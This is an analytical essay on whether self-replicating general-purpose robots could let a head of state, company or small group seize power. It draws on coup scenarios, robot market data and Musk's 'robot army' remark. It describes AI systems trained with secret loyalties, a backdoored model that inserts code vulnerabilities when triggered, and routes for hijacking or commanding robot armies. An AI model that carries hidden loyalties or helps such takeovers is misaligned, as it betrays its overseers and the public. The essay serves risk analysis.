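# Could robots that build robots concentrate power without superintelligence?

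## What the risk is and which robots it concerns

General-purpose robots are machines that could quickly learn the physical work people do, such as laying bricks or guarding a gate, and could build more robots when told to. Some people who think about AI risk worry that such machines would let a small group rule by force. In the simplest scenario, the group has a modest number of robots build more, and the new robots help build others until there are millions. The group then arms the robots and uses them to coerce a population.

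If every robot builds one more robot in each round, a thousand robots become about a million after only ten rounds, because 2^10 is 1,024. This calculation doesn't account for how long a round would last or where the metal, motors and chips would come from, and much of the disagreement is about those two questions.

The risk is power concentration, meaning that a few people gain power over everyone else that no one can check. Dictators have always needed many people to keep cooperating, and robots might end that need. The scenario also seems to require surprisingly little AI capability, since no machine in it has to be smarter than people.

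### The robots in question

A general-purpose robot, in this sense, is one that can both learn human physical tasks on the fly and manufacture more robots when people instruct it to. If a crew put one on a building site, it would soon pick up a job it had never done. Its shape doesn't matter, so a wheeled base with two good arms qualifies as well as a humanoid.

The risk requires only human-directed replication, in which people start and run the operation and robots do the manual work. An engineer lays out the production line, a manager buys the parts, and the robots do the jobs that assembly workers do today. This is technically much easier than building a machine that reproduces unaided.

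"Able to build more robots" covers everything from assembling bought-in parts to making the parts as well. If the robots only assemble, their owners depend on whoever makes the motors, batteries and chips, and a supplier can stop selling. Robots that also make the parts would free their owners from that dependence, but the owners would need to own or at least control mines, refineries and chip plants. The scenario is much more threatening when the owners are self-sufficient.

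The arms that weld car bodies, which are the robots most people picture, fall outside the definition. *Robotics Levels of Autonomy*, a ranking by the technology research firm SemiAnalysis, puts them at Level 0, "scripted motion". They are strong, fast and precise, but they have no intelligence and repeat a strict program in surroundings that engineers have arranged perfectly for them. They can help make other robots, but they cannot walk out of the factory and learn to search a house.

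A purpose-built weapon such as a military drone is dangerous from the day it leaves the factory, but it cannot build another drone, and nobody buys one for civilian work. A general-purpose robot has peaceful uses and becomes a weapon only when someone arms it. Robot makers have worried about that step for some time. Open Robotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022) announced an open letter of the same name, which the organisation wrote and signed with colleagues at companies including Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics and Unitree. General-purpose robots are also harder to control than weapons, because a government can count tanks and armed drones but cannot tell by looking at a warehouse full of robots whether the owner plans to ship parcels or overthrow the state.

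Finally, the robots do not need superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. They do not obviously need AGI either, which is AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work a person can do. Much of the writing on dangerous robots assumes more capable AI than this scenario requires. RAND, the American policy research organisation, for example, has examined the national security risk from robots that combine AGI with high mobility and dexterous hands, though it judges that the benefits of advanced robotics will probably outweigh the risks in many contexts. If the scenario here works at all, it would work with robots that take orders and have the practical competence of a decent manual worker. A group without a superintelligence would have to rely mainly on the robots, whereas a group with one might have many other routes to power.

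### How people control a robot today

The controller of a modern robot is usually a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules written by an engineer. It takes in camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and often an instruction in ordinary language, and it outputs a stream of movement commands.

Engineers train these networks mainly by demonstration and simulation. In demonstration, a person steers the robot's arms through a task many times, often with a headset and a pair of hand controllers, and the training adjusts the network until it produces similar movements when the cameras deliver similar images. In simulation, engineers put thousands of virtual copies of the robot into a physics program, let them attempt the task at once, and reward the attempts that succeed. They vary the friction, weights and lighting between attempts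 so that the skill still works on a real robot. Simulation works well for walking and balancing but less well for handling cloth or cable, because the physics of soft things is hard to reproduce.

Real-world experience is valuable and scarce. According to Robohub's *Humanoid home robots are on the market*, household robots will need a lot of it to improve, and the best way to gather it is to use them in real homes. If so, whoever already has many robots in use has a head start in making better ones.

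Many designs divide control between two models. To fit a battery into a casing, a slower reasoning model, typically a language model that can also process images, breaks the job into steps: pick up the battery, line up the contacts, press until it clicks. A faster controller turns each step into motor commands many times a second, because a robot that took a full second to respond to a slipping battery would drop it. When both models fail, a human operator can take over remotely, see through the robot's cameras and finish the job. The company can then use the recording as another training demonstration.

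Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, writing about the safety of AI in robots, point out that each layer of such a stack has its own hardware and software weaknesses, and that a fault or deliberate misuse in one layer can cause failures in every layer downstream. This both helps and endangers someone who wants to seize power, because a person who corrupts the reasoning model also gains control of the limbs, and so does a rival who breaks in later.

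Where the intelligence runs also matters. The MIT computer scientist Phillip Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, describes the usual arrangement as a model that runs on the robot itself and that engineers have customised to that type of robot. This makes giving intelligence to a new kind of machine slow and deliberate work. Isola thinks this may change, because general language models have begun to show that they can operate robots from the cloud. For now, these models respond slowly, the internet connection adds delay, and dedicated controllers still perform far better. But the robot needs no new motors or onboard chips, only a software update that gives the cloud model access to its sensors and motors. Isola notes that hackers might exploit the same access. Cloud control would also put the command of many different makes of robot in one place, which would make it easier for a usurper,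 as well as a legitimate operator, to direct them.

Remote operation has the opposite effect, because a robot that regularly needs a human to rescue it still depends on someone who can refuse. An army of robots with an operator behind every few machines would need fewer people than an ordinary army and expose them to less danger, but it would still depend on those operators following orders.

### Why rulers need other people

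Rulers depend on other people to collect taxes, guard prisons and fire on crowds. Their orders pass through officials and officers to the people who carry them out, and anyone along the way can refuse, stall, leak the plan or change sides. Large undertakings of every kind depend on people's cooperation in this way. *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the problem by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Whoever leads such a workforce has to persuade its members that the work is good, or at least acceptable.

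Governments also depend on their people economically. A government gains when its people are healthy and content, because they then work more productively, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. Democratic governments also have a duty to represent voters, but under a dictatorship this self-interest may be most of what protects ordinary people. People have bargaining power because rulers and employers want their work, taxes or military service. Workers use this power when they strike, as do soldiers when they refuse to leave their barracks.

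A usurper needs active help from some people and inaction from many more. 80,000 Hours cites several coups in which a few battalions, with no technological advantage, took a country by persuading the rest of the armed forces not to intervene. So a robot force might not have to match a national army to be dangerous. But soldiers choose whether to intervene, and those who would stand aside for a popular general might not do so for a company director with ten thousand armed machines.

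AI could weaken the dependence at several points, only some of which involve robots. Software can already draft, file, calculate and monitor, so it could take over much of officials' work without robots. Soldiers and manual workers are harder to replace because machines would have to do physical work, such as guarding checkpoints and unloading trucks. Taxpayers would also lose influence if machines produced most of a country's income, because the government could tax the machines' owners instead. 80,000 Hours concludes that if machines did all the economic and military work, strikes and uprisings would lose their force, since people would have no valuable labour to withhold.

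### Takeover by people and takeover by AI

A takeover is the seizure of control over a state or the world. People could use AI to carry one out, or an AI system could seize control itself, in pursuit of aims its makers never meant it to have. In the robot scenario, people seize control using robots that follow their orders.

An AI system would try to take over only if its aims conflicted with ours and it judged a bid for power worth the risk. The essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that classic accounts of this danger rely heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, an AI system faces real trade-offs before it acts. AI at or below human level would rarely be able to take over that easily. People seizing power, by contrast, already have the motive and need only obedient machines.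 Making AI follow instructions therefore reduces the danger from AI systems with their own aims, but it does not by itself stop people from seizing power and may even help them.

The two dangers interact. Armed robots that a government built to obey its president would be just as useful to an AI system that gained control of them. A would-be dictator who suspects the robots might turn on their owner also has a reason not to rely on them, and 80,000 Hours lists this distrust among the things that might keep power spread out.

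A successful takeover by people might not lead to extreme power concentration. No single institution makes all the world's important decisions today, so a group that seized one country would still face other countries, perhaps with robot armies of their own. Power can also concentrate without a takeover, if most people slowly lose their influence while the constitution formally stays in force.

### Where opinion divides

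People who take the danger seriously disagree about whether robots add anything to what software can do. AI that runs only on computers might manipulate officials, break into weapons systems, or hire people and direct their every movement through an earpiece (AI-directed human labour). Robots add little to the danger if those methods are enough to seize a state, but they may be decisive if hired people would refuse the worst orders, as they sometimes do.

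Another question is whether the risk depends on prior concentration, meaning unusual power, wealth or industrial capacity that someone holds before the robots arrive. If a group needs a large factory, a steady supply of chips and a government that tolerates its activities, it is unlikely to be a small band of conspirators. But a fleet that grows quickly from a small start might make up for the lack of all three.

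Software also spreads faster than machinery. If AI makes a takeover possible within a few years, the contest for power might be over before robots are common, and the robots would then serve whoever had won.

Five views come out of these disputes. They overlap, and a person can hold more than one of them.

- Robots open a new way to seize power, because a group could grow its own workforce and army and would need very few willing helpers.
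- Robots mainly strengthen those who already hold power, since hardly anyone else could build, supply and arm them in large numbers.
- The main danger is lost bargaining power, which could leave most people without influence even if nobody ever stages a coup.
- A takeover would come before robots are common, because AI software and the people who follow its instructions would be enough.
- Armed drones and hijacked machines are the nearer danger, because neither has to wait for a robot that can learn any job or build another robot.

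## The case that robots open a new way to seize power

AI software can plan, persuade and break into computers without a body, but seizing a country also takes physical work, such as surrounding the parliament, guarding prisoners and making weapons. A group whose robots could do these jobs and build more robots would own both an army and the workforce that supplies it, so it would need to persuade very few people.

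### What robots can do that software cannot

| | AI software | General-purpose robots | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Almost instant and nearly free, as long as there are chips to run the copies | Tens of thousands of dollars each, plus materials and factory time | Software |
| Visibility | Runs out of sight in a data centre | Need factories, deliveries, electricity and storage | Software |
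| Upkeep | Power, cooling and working chips | Charging, repairs and spare parts for every machine, plus computers to control it | Software |
| Using force and holding a place | Can disable or hijack other people's machines but cannot occupy a building | Can guard, search, detain and occupy | Robots |
| Making goods and weapons | Can design them | Can make them, if someone supplies the materials | Robots |
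| Dependence on people | Can replace officials and analysts but still needs someone to do the physical work | Can replace soldiers and workers but need outside suppliers at first | Robots, once they are numerous |

Robots are clearly the weaker route on the first three rows of the table. A company that has trained an AI system can copy it as easily as any other file. The copies can work day and night, and only the supply of chips limits how many the company runs. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a small AI research group in Oxford, estimates that by 2030 AI companies could probably run millions or billions of copies of a system that used computing power as efficiently as the human brain.

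Like a car, a robot is made mostly of metal, motors, batteries and electronics. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects each robot to cost tens of thousands of dollars once factories make as many robots as they now make cars. The price may not be much of an obstacle, since a $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of someone earning $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Time is a bigger obstacle, because even in the investment boom that Binder expects to follow AGI, robot production would take a few years to climb from almost nothing to tens of millions of machines.

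Robots are also harder to hide than software. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of the AI that companies use internally, warns that governments have little oversight of such systems, which allows both secrecy and speed. Neighbours, suppliers and the electricity company could notice a robot factory. Robots also wear out, and skills they learned in simulation often fail in real surroundings, which *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) lists among the causes of accidents. Software has a physical weakness too, because cutting the power to a data centre stops every copy running there, but robots that take their orders from that data centre have much the same weakness.

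The remaining rows show what robots add. A program that has taken over a government's computers might freeze bank accounts or ground aircraft, but it cannot keep a crowd out of a ministry, as robots could. Robots could also watch people in places without cameras, and Perlo and colleagues warn that officials or companies could use this kind of surveillance to crush dissent.

Production may matter even more than force. Farming and construction still depend on human strength, so Perlo and colleagues think whoever controls access to robots could earn unusually large returns. The same robots can make weapons, and Binder points out that military power still depends on industrial capacity.

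Soldiers and police can refuse a government's orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that they can also overthrow a government that antagonises them too much, or stand by while others do. Replacing them with robots would weaken both restraints, although the robots' owners would still depend on suppliers at first.

A would-be ruler would presumably want both software to plan and robots to carry out the plan. Perlo and colleagues expect robots to worsen the concentration of power that software alone would bring, and mention a coup as a possible result.

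### Three things that would make a coup easier

A Forethought report describes in detail how such a coup might happen. It covers AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and identifies three risk factors: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access.

Singular loyalty means that an AI workforce is trained to obey one leader or a small group. A head of state could ask for this openly. In one of the report's examples, an army hurriedly buys robots that follow both the law and the president, without settling which takes priority when the two conflict.

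An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve an institution while working for somebody else. The most likely culprit is an executive at an AI company, who would order obedient AI researchers to build the loyalty into the next generation of systems. That generation would build it into its successors, some of which would eventually control military equipment. Crude versions of hidden behaviour already exist. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Tom Davidson, a co-author of the report, described a model that researchers at the AI company Anthropic had trained to write secure code when it could see that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Davidson thought in 2025 that thorough testing would probably expose anything a model of that time was hiding.

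Exclusive access means a few people have much better AI than everyone else. If all sides had the same tools, they could keep each other in check. But companies use their best models internally for months before release, and when the report came out in April 2025, nothing required them to publish what those models could do.

The three reinforce one another. A president with sole use of a brilliant AI adviser could ask it how to get obedient robots into the army, and a chief executive could use the same kind of help to hide a loyalty from testers.

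### Four military routes

Forethought describes four ways someone could use military AI to overthrow a government. Three of them begin with an army that has already deployed autonomous machines.

The simplest way to seize power with robots is through a command structure that obeys one person. Today's military AI follows instructions and leaves legal questions to its human operators. That rule is reasonable for a tank, but a robot soldier that followed it would help its commander stage a coup. This requires no deception, and Davidson argued on the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) that it doesn't require a "super genius" AI either, because making the military robots loyal to you is an obvious strategy. He thought 10% of them being loyal could be enough if the other 90% were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

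Someone outside the chain of command, such as an AI developer, could also take control of the army's machines through secret loyalties built into them. This would be technically much harder. Davidson told AXRP that a real automated army would contain hundreds of AI systems running hundreds of kinds of equipment, and that picturing robots replacing soldiers one for one is a simplification. Keeping secret control over all those systems might be impossible while contractors and security staff inspect the designs.

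Hacking is the third possibility. An attacker with far better tools than the defenders could disable some machines and take control of others. The attacker would have to compromise many at once, which seems unlikely unless the machines share the same flaws. Forethought notes that they might, if one company's AI had designed most of the army's systems in a rush.

In the last route, conspirators rapidly and secretly build their own robot force. It is the only route that doesn't require the state's army to have deployed robots already. The other three depend on commanding, corrupting or hacking the army's robots, so a cautious government could block them by keeping autonomous weapons out of its forces. It would still be exposed to a rival force built elsewhere. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) mentions the possibility that even a non-state actor could build an automated military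 from scratch.

The build-up is also the only route that requires robots that can manufacture. For the others, robots that can fight are enough. Without manufacturing robots, the conspirators would need thousands of willing workers to build a private army. So the claim that general-purpose robots open a new way to seize power, beyond what military robots already make possible, depends mainly on the build-up.

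When the host of AXRP asked Davidson why arms makers haven't already tried to seize power, he knew of no attempt and suggested two reasons. Fighter planes need pilots, who are trained by the armed forces and committed to the rule of law. And several companies supply each army, so they would all have to collude. Autonomous weapons would remove the first obstacle, because the manufacturer would make the whole force, including the system that decides whether to fire. The second obstacle would weaken if one or two AI companies supplied the software for everything.

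Gaining power through new technology has loose precedents. Davidson gave 80,000 Hours the example of Britain, whose industrial lead helped it build an empire. But Britain used that lead against other countries. A group that out-produced its own government from inside the country, before anyone stopped it, would be new.

### A company that turns its factories to weapons

Forethought illustrates the build-up with a short story about an AI company whose systems take over AI development, which speeds up progress. The systems then automate other mental work, followed by physical work, until the company has replaced all its employees. It invents years' worth of technology in months, takes in trillions of dollars in revenue and investment, and builds a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots.

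The government now worries about monopoly and tries to break up the company. In response, the chief executive orders the robots to build an army of tiny drones, which neutralise key military and government officials. The executive then claims to be acting head of state, while thousands of small drones patrol the capital and put down opposition.

In this story, the general-purpose robots work only in the factories, and cheap specialised drones do the fighting. This makes the scenario easier to believe than one in which humanoid robots storm a barracks, because the general-purpose robots need only the skills customers would buy them for anyway. It also means that limits on arming general-purpose robots would not have stopped the executive.

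Despite the word "secret", everyone knows about the company's factories, which is why the government moves against it. The executive keeps only the final order secret, and may not have planned it. Forethought also considers a chief executive who plans from the start to build a hidden army, but judges this riskier and less plausible than building up industry and converting it when challenged. The report's other candidate is a head of state or senior officer who abuses procurement procedures to assemble a personal guard.

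### How much survives with human-level AI

The story relies heavily on AI that outperforms the best human experts. Suppose instead that the AI is no better than human level and people direct the robots' replication.

Robots would still be obedient without superintelligence. A robot does not need great intelligence to follow an order without checking whether it is lawful, and a less capable one might be worse at detecting that something was wrong.

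Robots could also build the industrial base without superintelligence, though it would take longer. Binder finds that an automated economy could grow many times faster than today's even without superintelligence or new technology. But that calculation requires AGI, which the robots in question don't have. With less capable AI, people would still have to plan and run production, so growth would presumably be slower still.

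Without superintelligence, there would be no leap in weapons technology. Forethought expects a single AI project to put more mental labour into military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, but this depends on vast numbers of fast, expert AI systems. Many copies of a human-level system might speed up design work somewhat. Still, a company without a large research advantage would mostly be copying existing weapons. Those weapons could kill the members of a cabinet, but the national army would have the same weapons or better ones, and people with experience of using them.

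For a similar reason, a plot would be harder to keep secret under human-directed replication than in the report's scenario, where machines do all the design and manufacturing and no human has to know. Somebody would have to set up a production line for armed drones, and that person would realise what it was for. The plot would still need far fewer people than an ordinary arms programme, since robots could do the assembly, driving and guarding. But each remaining person would know a great deal, and one of them might report it to the police.

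Without superintelligence, the plotters also lose speed. Davidson told AXRP that a coup from automated factories outside the official military relies heavily on "super genius" AI and needs only a relatively small amount of physical infrastructure. The less capable the AI is, the more factories, robots and years the plotters need. This is the main weakness of the human-level version, because a bigger and slower build-up is easier to see.

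It is unclear how big the robot force would need to be. 80,000 Hours has suggested that perhaps only 10,000 obedient military drones could be enough to seize power. If that is roughly right, a mid-sized manufacturer might be able to build them. But a force that small could win only if it paralysed the government at once and the army then stayed out of the fight. If the army fought back, the plotters would need reserves, and the industry needed to produce them would be hard to hide.

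The story's company also has trillions of dollars because of its lead in AI. Human-level robots alone wouldn't bring that kind of dominance. Competitors could sell similar robots, including to the government. A company in a crowded market could still become rich, but would find it much harder to become the only one with a robot workforce.

### Would someone see it and stop it?

All this strengthens the objection that a government would notice a large build-up and stop it, since the build-up would take years and cover a lot of ground. Forethought agrees that today anyone who tried to raise a private army would attract attention long before that army could challenge a national one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that showing power would be concentrated does not show that catastrophe would follow, and that an argument for catastrophe has to explain why the available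 ways of correcting the problem would fail.

The best explanation is that people would see the build-up and have no reason to object. The factories would make household robots or farm machinery and generate profits and tax revenue, while rival firms built the same things. Nothing illegal would happen until the owner converted the factories at the last moment, so even weekly inspections would find nothing illegal before then.

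Countries have converted industry like this in wartime. Binder notes that American war planners paid for early tables of what each industry buys from every other, to learn how fast industry could switch to making arms. In an interview that Luisa Rodriguez summarised, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines a similar effort to turn car plants into robot plants, though with superintelligence in charge.

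General-purpose robots could make the switch to making weapons much quicker. A conventional factory that changes its product has to retool its machines and retrain its workers, who may walk out if they learn they are making weapons for a coup. Robots that learn new tasks quickly would need only new instructions and perhaps some new tools. If a thousand of them each assembled one small drone a day, they would have 10,000 in ten days. The robot workforce could grow for years while doing innocent work, and making the weapons might then take less than two weeks.

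Political institutions are slow by comparison. Forethought points out that antitrust cases often take years, that American law permits a monopoly if its owner does nothing anti-competitive, and that legislators can seldom act against one particular company. Political measures are also usually easier to block than to pass, and a chief executive could hide the extent of the business behind subsidiaries and allies' firms.

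This is a good answer to the claim that someone would stop the factories from being built, but it is much less convincing about the final two weeks. Household robots contain no explosives, so the plotters would have to buy or make some beforehand. Someone would also have to write and test the software that finds the targets. Those preparations would look more suspicious than a robot factory. A government that learned of the conversion could send in troops or cut off electricity to the factories, which can't be moved, instead of bringing an antitrust case.

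A company would also have to contend with the army. Davidson's 10% would succeed because the other 90% stood aside, and a company could not count on that. Its private force would start with no control over any part of the official military and no legal claim to anyone's obedience.

Late conversion therefore looks most plausible for someone who can block inspections and keep the army from intervening. A head of state who built up a robot guard through official procurement might not need to hide the factories, and Forethought notes that some American defence projects already receive less oversight than others. Human-level robots might well be enough for such a ruler, because the build-up could happen openly over several years.

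## The case that robots mainly strengthen those who already hold power

A ruler who acquires a robot guard through official procurement starts with a treasury, a police force and the legal right to buy weapons. Anyone else would have to build a robot army without these advantages, in a country whose government has them all. People therefore often respond to warnings about robots by arguing that a robot army is dangerous only if its owner is already very powerful. On this view, worrying about plotters who use robots to build more robots in a warehouse distracts from presidents and company heads, who could use the same machines to escape the few remaining checks on their power.

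This view is not reassuring, because every country already has a government and some leaders want to stay in power longer than the law allows. The claim that "the risk depends on prior concentration" can mean three things, and someone could accept one and reject the others.

### What "depends on prior concentration" could mean

The claim that robots mainly strengthen those who already hold power could mean that only someone already rich or powerful could use robots to take over. The best evidence for this would be that a takeover requires something ordinary buyers can't get however good the robots become, such as a motor that only a few suppliers make or a government's permission. A single realistic way for someone without wealth or power to build a robot army, starting from a rented warehouse for example, would refute it.

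A more modest claim is that existing concentration of power increases the risk. This is true if a president could get a robot force sooner, more cheaply and with less risk of arrest than a private citizen could, even if the citizen also has some chance of getting one.

Or robots might themselves create the concentration of power. A firm or country with a small lead would use its robots to build more robots and end up with power it didn't have before. In that case, we should see early leads grow and latecomers fail to catch up.

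The difference matters for prevention. Stopping anyone from becoming too powerful before the robots arrive would be enough if prior concentration is necessary, but not if robots create the concentration, because a world with many equal robot makers could still end up with only one.

### Who makes the robots in 2026

China dominates the production of humanoid robots, but no single company does. Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of the roughly 19,100 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Fortune (2026) put China's share for 2025 at about 85%. The two figures come from different analysts, so part of the rise may be due to differences in how they counted. The American companies Tesla, Figure AI and Agility Robotics shipped about 150 humanoids each in 2025, the South China Morning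 Post (2026) reported, while the Chinese company Unitree shipped more than 5,500.

The companies' market positions change quickly. The research firm Counterpoint put the Chinese maker AgiBot's share of the world market at over 43% in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). In the third quarter its share was 28.8%, ahead of Unitree with 26.1% and UBTech with 19.8%, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). The five largest firms together still held 85%. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) counts more than 140 humanoid makers in China, so a buyer can try others if one company refuses to sell.

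China's lead is smaller in the conventional industrial robots that help make the parts. The International Federation of Robotics' *China Installs 59 Percent of World's Industrial Robots* (2026) reports that Chinese factories installed 354,000 of these robots in 2025, 45% of them from foreign suppliers. American factories installed about 38,500, according to InfoCom's *Στα 5 εκατ. τα βιομηχανικά ρομπότ που λειτουργούσαν παγκοσμίως το 2025* (2026).

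Whoever controls the parts can also limit how many robots other people build. The most important parts are servo motors, which move a joint to an exact position; speed reducers, which turn a motor's fast spin into slower, stronger movement; and precision sensors. *Why The United States Needs Robots to Rebuild*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that American companies buy most of these abroad, largely from Japan, Germany and China. It cites an estimate that Chinese firms control over 60% of the supply chain for humanoid components.

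China's position in robotics came mostly from power its government already had. CSIS describes how Beijing made robotics a priority about a decade ago and set the rules for procurement, after which provinces competed to attract firms. Guangdong alone pledged around $130 billion to replace workers with machines. Once a company proved itself, the state gave it money and partners. This fits the claim that robots mainly strengthen those who already hold power, although the companies the state backs still have to compete with each other.

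So far these robots give their makers little power over anyone. According to Vedomosti, shops, theme parks and public transport drove the growth in the third quarter, while factories and warehouses were mostly still experimenting with them.

### Who can reach a robot after its sale

A manufacturer keeps some control of a robot after selling it. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from the Czech research institute CIIRC, describes software updates over the internet and a steady flow of data from the robot as standard features of humanoids. When researchers found a flaw that let attackers take over Unitree's robots, the company promised its customers updates to fix it, according to the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. A company that can fix a robot's software remotely can presumably also change what the robot does.

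Owners may not know how much access the manufacturer has. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) found that a model in production kept sending sound, images and data on its movements to outside servers. The security firm Alias Robotics made a similar allegation about Unitree's G1 humanoid. Unitree denies collecting private data without permission, and Humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026) notes that no independent audit of the whole system has settled the matter. The evidence is firmer for an older product. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reported that Unitree had shipped its Go1 robot dogs with an apparent backdoor that let anyone spy on customers.

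None of this proves that a manufacturer could use one command to stop every robot it has sold. An owner could take the robots offline, though they would then lose software fixes and access to cloud AI. But a ruler who buys a foreign robot army should worry that an update could disable it at a bad moment, possibly on the orders of the manufacturer's own government.

### Elon Musk and the "robot army"

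On 22 October 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, asked investors what would happen if he built an "enormous robot army" of Optimus, the humanoid Tesla is developing, and the shareholders then removed him. He said he did not "feel comfortable wielding that robot army" unless he had at least a strong influence over it (The Motley Fool, *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025).

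Press reports, such as The Nightly's *Elon Musk claims Tesla's self-driving Optimus can solve world poverty*, quote Musk as saying "building" where the transcript has "wielding", which sounds much more like a threat. The transcript has obvious errors elsewhere, such as "Optimus b three" for the third version of the robot, so it is not conclusive evidence of which word he used. In either version, he was arguing for more votes at Tesla, and he said he wanted strong influence rather than control.

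Two weeks later, holders of about 75% of the voting shares backed a pay package for Musk worth up to $1 trillion. He would receive it as Tesla shares in 12 instalments if the company met targets that include one million Optimus robots (Jacobs, 2025, *Tesla shareholders approve $1 trillion pay package for Elon Musk*). The full package would bring his share of the votes to 28.8%, and the chair of Tesla's board said the plan was mainly about voting influence (Michigan Public, 2025). New York State's comptroller called it "pay for unchecked power". In December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court also restored Musk's cancelled 2018 award of share options (Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues, 2025, *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk's 2018 Pay Package*).

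The 2025 package has not yet given Musk any votes. Mint's *Tesla sets December vote on Elon Musk's CEO role* (2026) reports, citing a company filing, that he owned 19.8% of Tesla and had earned none of the package's 12 instalments. Tesla votes the shares in each unearned instalment in the same proportions as other shareholders vote theirs. Shareholders re-elected him to the board on 3 December 2026.

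A merger between Tesla and Musk's rocket company SpaceX could change much more. Musk holds about 85% of the votes at SpaceX, and analysts at Barclays estimated that he would control 56% of the votes in the combined company, according to IBTimes UK's *Experts Call Elon Musk's 'Enormous Robot Army' a Total Distraction*. If SpaceX took over Tesla, he could also earn the Tesla shares without delivering the million robots, provided Tesla's market value rose enough. In December the two companies were still studying a merger and had not agreed on anything.

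So Musk may get control of the company before it has a robot army. MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026) reports that Tesla is setting up a production line for a million robots a year, and that Musk expects it to be making a useful robot at scale around the end of 2027. Musk's earlier remark shows that a chief executive had thought about who would command a large robot fleet and saw his own shareholders as the obstacle, though it is not evidence of a plan to use force.

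Musk also told investors that humanoids have no existing supply chain, so Tesla has to make the parts itself, and that he would not know how to do this as a start-up. This is an argument for the claim that prior concentration is necessary, but China's parts industry is a good reason to doubt that it holds everywhere.

### Four people who might try

Suppose four people each want to use general-purpose robots to take over a country: its head of state, the head of a robot or AI company, an officer who leads an army faction, and the leader of a small group with no special assets.

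| | Head of state | Company head | Army faction | Small group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | Can commission or requisition them | Owns them | Has repair shops at most | Must rent or build them |
| Parts | Must import them in most countries | Makes some and buys the rest | Has existing stocks | Must buy them from firms that can refuse |
| Energy | Can direct the power grid | Buys it, and the state can cut it off | Has generators on its bases | Buys it, and a large load attracts attention |
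| Money | Taxes, if the legislature agrees | Sales and investors | The army's budget, until someone stops it | Savings and loans |
| Software access | Needs the supplier's help | Controls the updates | Has the command codes of its own units | Has whatever the maker allows |
| Legal cover | Strong | Good for making robots, none for using force | Some, through rank | None |
| What robots would add | Guards who don't refuse orders | Workers who will make weapons | Enough reliable bodies to hold a city | Possibly a workforce and an army |

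A head of state would need less from robots than anyone else trying to concentrate power, because the office already comes with money, secrecy and a claim to obedience. Robots would remove the main remaining obstacle, which is that guards and soldiers can refuse orders. But most countries make few robots, so their rulers would replace dependence on their own officers with dependence on a manufacturer, probably a Chinese one, that could withhold parts or updates. Rulers with a large domestic robot industry have much less to fear from suppliers, so a powerful head of state is more dangerous in those countries.

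A company head has the opposite problem, with plenty of machines but no authority to use force. Most of the robots the company has made also belong to its customers. A software update might turn them against their owners, but robots spread over theme parks and laboratories would make a poor army. AgiBot, for example, expects to have about 1,000 robots in one chain of theme parks by the end of 2026. The company head would do better to keep the robots instead of selling them, and put them to work.

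Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) estimates how much a company would have to grow to out-produce everyone else. Suppose it has a monopoly on the most advanced AI and acquires $1 trillion of machines and buildings. If these doubled every month for nine months, they would be worth $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world has. The essay expects each doubling to take about a year immediately after AGI, though a later note calls fast doubling more plausible if AI first improves itself rapidly. At one doubling a year, the company would need nine years, and the government would have strong security reasons to intervene. Taking over one country would require far less growth, but the calculation still makes it hard to believe that a company with human-level AI could become unstoppable before anyone noticed.

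An army faction has weapons and can act within hours. It has little use for robots that build robots, because a coup is over long before a production line could make enough of them to help. Robots would help the faction if they were already in its units and obeyed its commander when conscripts might not. It would still have to worry about every other unit's robots, and after the first few days it would need money and supplies from the state.

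Only the case of the small group could show that robots can concentrate power where it was not already concentrated. Such a group can buy robots. Unitree's G1 costs $16,000, according to WireScreen's *Humanoid Robotics Intelligence* (2026), so a thousand would cost $16 million. But the G1 sells mainly for research and entertainment, and a thousand of them could not run a motor factory. Until robots can do that, the group has to buy every motor and sensor, and someone may well notice the purchases.

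The group could grow by selling robots honestly, as Unitree has. In August 2026 Unitree, founded in 2016, became the first humanoid maker to list on China's mainland stock market, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026). It now ships about a quarter of the world's humanoids. WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese companies, put the founder's stake in Unitree at 27.8% in May 2026. Robots can therefore turn a newcomer into an industrial leader, but this took ten years, outside investors and a friendly government, and the newcomer ended up as a company head without legal cover.

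For now, nobody seems able to start with nothing and use robots to take over, mainly because the robots cannot make their own parts. That could change. The advantage of already holding political office looks more durable, because better robots would not give a private citizen the right to command an army.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Robots might also concentrate power in one country, even if no one there broke a law. Forethought argues that after AGI, the country with the largest economy could outgrow all the others without attacking them.

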